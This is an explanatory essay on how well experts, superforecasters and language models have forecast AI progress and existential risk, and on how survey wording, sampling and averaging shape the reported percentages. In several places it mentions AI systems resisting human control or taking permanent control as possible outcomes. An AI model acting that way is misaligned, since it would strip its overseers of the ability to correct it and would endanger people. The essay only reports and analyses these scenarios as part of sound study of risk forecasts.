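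Both groups underestimated AI progress on the questions the institute has since been able to check. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI models reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. On MMLU, the exam covering 57 subjects, superforecasters gave an average chance of about 7% that AI would score as high as it later did, and experts gave 25%.

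Superforecasters have since changed their dates substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the institute's spring 2026 round, in which the panel forecast when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

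A less cautious group did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025, in a survey that Epoch AI later scored. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or on X. Half expected HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

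| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
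| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks and too high on one. They did worse on questions about the world outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern threefold. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the revenue error, but even someone who started from the right figure and expected sales to triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

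### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd made the widest comparison of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

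The gap between forecasts and results was largest on FrontierMath. In August 2025 Todd, then a LEAP panelist, forecast that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The top score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Panelists also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks of three to three and a half hours at 80% reliability. Todd reports that it had reached three hours in April.

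He traces his errors to two habits. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal numbers of percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, so the same amount of progress would raise a score of 10% to about 20%, not 12%.

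AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved one of the Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

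### How the choice of questions favors one side

Others who scored forecasts from the same years reached the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August it had resolved five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code.

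Both verdicts can be correct. Predictions become famous by being bold, and bold predictions are more likely to give too early a date. Todd's evidence is mostly benchmark scores and revenue, which AI companies work hardest to raise.

Another reason benchmarks favor fast forecasts is that forecasters need questions with clear answers, and models learn best from tasks that have them. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, noticed this when she scored her own 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. By August AI had solved the problem and, in her view, had met the journal prediction in spirit. But no AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, which she had also put at 20%, and she wasn't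 sure that one had organized a child's birthday party, which she had put at 80%.

The date of a review also affects which errors it finds. If someone forecasts a score of 32% by December, a model that scores 40% in June shows that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until December is over. A review in October, like Todd's, will therefore find a larger share of errors on the slow side than a review of the same forecasts in January. For instance, his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looks too high, but its deadline hasn't passed. The timing can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it may exaggerate how one-sided the errors were.

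### The questions behind the percentages

None of these scores concern extinction. For that there are only stated probabilities, and the numbers that newspapers compare often answer different questions.

The largest recent survey is by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, which collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, received answers from about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%.

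A smaller survey, in February 2026, covered 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk who attended the same private summit and agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so these figures also include the risk from nuclear war and engineered plagues. The respondents had also chosen their careers partly because they already thought the danger was large.

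LEAP set a different threshold. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once for a world in which AI remains only a capable assistant in 2030 and once for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

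| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |
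| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |

The two 10% figures in the table are for different outcomes, so they don't confirm each other. If AI took permanent control without killing anyone, that would count only as the AI researchers' outcome, while if it caused a plague that killed a billion people and civilization recovered, that would count only as LEAP's.

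Forecasters give higher probabilities to lesser disasters. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 specialists in AI risk, put the chance of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years at 10% without further safeguards from companies and governments. Hurricane Katrina's damage exceeded the $100 billion threshold used in both forecasts.

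### Individual estimates and their conditions

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a figure of 10% didn't seem unreasonable to him. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which summarizes the series of filmed interviews in which Nanda and Irving spoke, gives no timeframe for either estimate.

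Individual estimates like these are a poor guide to what researchers in general think. The makers of the filmed interviews say they found people through their own contacts, and that those with something to say were more willing to be interviewed. A Swedish newspaper got a much wider range of answers when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050, as reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others thought the evidence for any such catastrophe was very weak, and a third group declined to give a number because too little is known.

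Conditions and deadlines easily get lost when journalists and researchers summarize these figures. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, which runs to 2036, but the summary above the article says "this decade", which ends years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake. It asked LEAP experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the error after a critic pointed it out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

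A low estimate may also depend on an unstated assumption. A commenter on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that some optimists are probably counting on governments to restrict the technology. Some LEAP forecasters reasoned this way, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. If a government used their low estimates to justify not regulating, the estimates would no longer apply, because the forecasters had assumed there would be regulation.

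### What a probability means without a frequency

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentages of doom "absolutely unscientific", according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, because nobody has records of civilizations that built superintelligence. An insurer can say that a house has a 0.3% chance of burning down this year because it has records of millions of houses.

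A probability can also express how strongly someone believes something. A person who gives an event a 10% chance regards it as about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of ten, and should be willing to bet at those odds. We can test forecasters who give many such probabilities, and superforecasters earn their title by doing well on these tests. If a forecaster is good, about ten of every hundred events they give a 10% chance should happen.

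Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, another gives 0.1%, and a listener finds them equally credible. The first forecaster is then giving survival a 90% chance, and the second 99.9%. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 47% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.999). What happens before then, such as whether AI systems resist control as they become more capable, could change that confidence much more.

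AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods gives a modest defense of asking researchers for forecasts anyway. People often said that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, which would have been strongly reassuring if true, but the survey showed it was false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, stated or not, and many informed guesses may be better than one unexamined guess. But Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and treats them as grounds for closer study.

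A rough number is enough for many decisions. Airlines would ground a type of aircraft whether its chance of crashing on each flight was 1% or 10%. The exact figure matters more for decisions where both options have serious downsides, such as whether to halt AI research that might also cure diseases.

### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts can measure the effect of wording because it gives different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which one question was about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general. The median answer was 5%. When another version covered only cases in which people fail to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though the second outcome is part of the first and so can't be more probable. Naming a cause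 evidently makes a disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, according to the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their coauthors.

Dates depend on wording even more. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to justify, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Perhaps researchers thought of work like writing and calculating when asked about tasks, and of surgeons, priests and kindergarten teachers when asked about occupations.

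The two dates also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. Each researcher supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. People also tend to give later dates when a survey names a year and asks for the probability than when it names a probability and asks for the year.

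Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. As part of its work on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the American public. Those who answered in percent gave a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of about 2%. Another group filled in the blank in "1 in ___", next to some examples of rare events, and their median was about 1 in 30 million. This suggests that someone with only a vague feeling that a disaster is possible but unlikely may write 2% or 5% because those look like small numbers. Experts are more used to numbers, and the result doesn't show that their 10% really means one in a million.

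Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because researchers can consider the risk that likely and still worry more about something else.

### Who answers the survey

A response rate of 10% leaves room for bias, because the 90% who didn't respond may think differently. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 round complained that its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. They also noted the organizers' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has given much attention to that threat. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific society for AI, read the questions and declined to take part.

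AI Impacts has good evidence against the suspicion that worried people produced its survey's result. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5% in 2023.

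But the same finding makes the median weaker evidence about the actual risk. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as the rest, the median may reflect little expertise. Being good at designing neural networks doesn't obviously qualify someone to judge whether a superintelligence would seize power, a question that also depends on politics, biology and the security of computer networks.

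Other gaps in the sample could make the figure too high or too low. In 2023, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of risk. The survey draws its names from venues where the leading AI companies now publish less, so it probably underrepresents their researchers, who know the newest systems best but also have the most to gain from them.

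The answers were almost two years old when most people read them. In 2026, AI produced the kind of mathematics that these researchers had not expected until about 2054. Their forecasts for HLMI had already moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, and would probably be earlier still today.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

The researchers' median answer is 10%, but the mean is 18% because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

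The method of averaging affects the result. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The last column shows the result of multiplying their odds together and taking the fifth root, which some forecasters prefer because it gives equal weight to equal ratios.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Average of the odds (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 60% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 60% | 10% | 20% | 5% |

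In the second row, the most optimistic researcher's estimate is a hundred times lower. This hardly changes the mean or the median, but it cuts the geometric average by more than half. No method is right for every purpose. If a listener thinks that exactly one of the five researchers is right but has no idea which, the mean is the right probability to use. If the listener thinks that all five are making noisy guesses at the same thing, the median or the geometric average is safer, because one extreme answer has less effect on the median, and the geometric average treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

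A high answer also doesn't always mean that the respondent is alarmed. Psychologists have found that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and every such answer raises the mean. Even among the researchers in the 2023 survey who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

Superforecasters gave the lowest probabilities of extinction in 2022, and they have the best-documented skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the year 2100 is about 27,000 days away. Superforecasters also learn from frequent feedback on elections,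 prices and wars, and they have had none on extinction.

Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't so far shown whose long-range views deserve more trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its tournament in 2025, participants who had done well on the resolved questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who had done badly. In Epoch AI's scores for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

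The superforecasters' errors weaken their low estimate to the extent that it assumed slow progress. LEAP's experts thought a deadly catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives about 2%. This correction is crude, since the ratio comes from other people's answers about a different outcome, but it suggests that underestimating AI's speed explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and the people who say 10% or 25%.

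### Why informed people still disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to close the gap between people worried about AI and skeptics by having 11 of each read and debate for eight weeks. Neither side moved much. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 about 20 percentage points higher than the typical skeptic, whose estimate was close to zero.

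The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best they found to be resolved within a few years, but the answer would close the gap by only about one point out of the 20. The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. A large part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the world could change that much.

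In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, with people who hadn't agreed to debate one another. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value, then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs. On existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships.

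These disputes came mainly from disagreement about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts or values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree on what today's systems can do. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep up. For example, he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century without a fault, and that nobody could try again after extinction.

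Podcast guests may argue differently in private, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about which premises are true. But the result gives some reason for hope, because evidence can in principle settle a forecast but not a difference in values. How fast AI improves is already becoming clearer. Whether people can recover from a serious failure of control is harder to learn safely, because the decisive evidence would be one they didn't recover from.

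### What 241 language models answered

AI systems' estimates look similar to the researchers'. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, five times at each reasoning setting. The median was 10%. The middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers in 2023. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause given in 88% of answers.

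This is weaker evidence than the opinions of 241 more experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human text, which probably included the question and the published results. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Companies also train their models to answer sensitive questions in a measured way, which may help explain the 10% figure.

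Averaging many forecasts is better than relying on one only if their errors differ. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The errors of models that share most of their training text may be even more strongly correlated. If someone reads the AI Impacts survey and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion, the chatbot may simply repeat the survey.

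Two of Kauk's results don't look like pure repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Models that reasoned longer gave the same best guess but allowed for worse outcomes. Capable models might have information about their own abilities that weaker ones lack, but they might equally have absorbed more of what worried people write. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

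Language models have become good at other kinds of forecasting. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested that AI had matched superforecasters. But the questions in those contests resolve within months, so the results don't show whether the models' estimates of extinction are accurate, and the same is true for superforecasters. Kauk suggests withholding the published estimates from a model's training to see whether it still estimates 10%.
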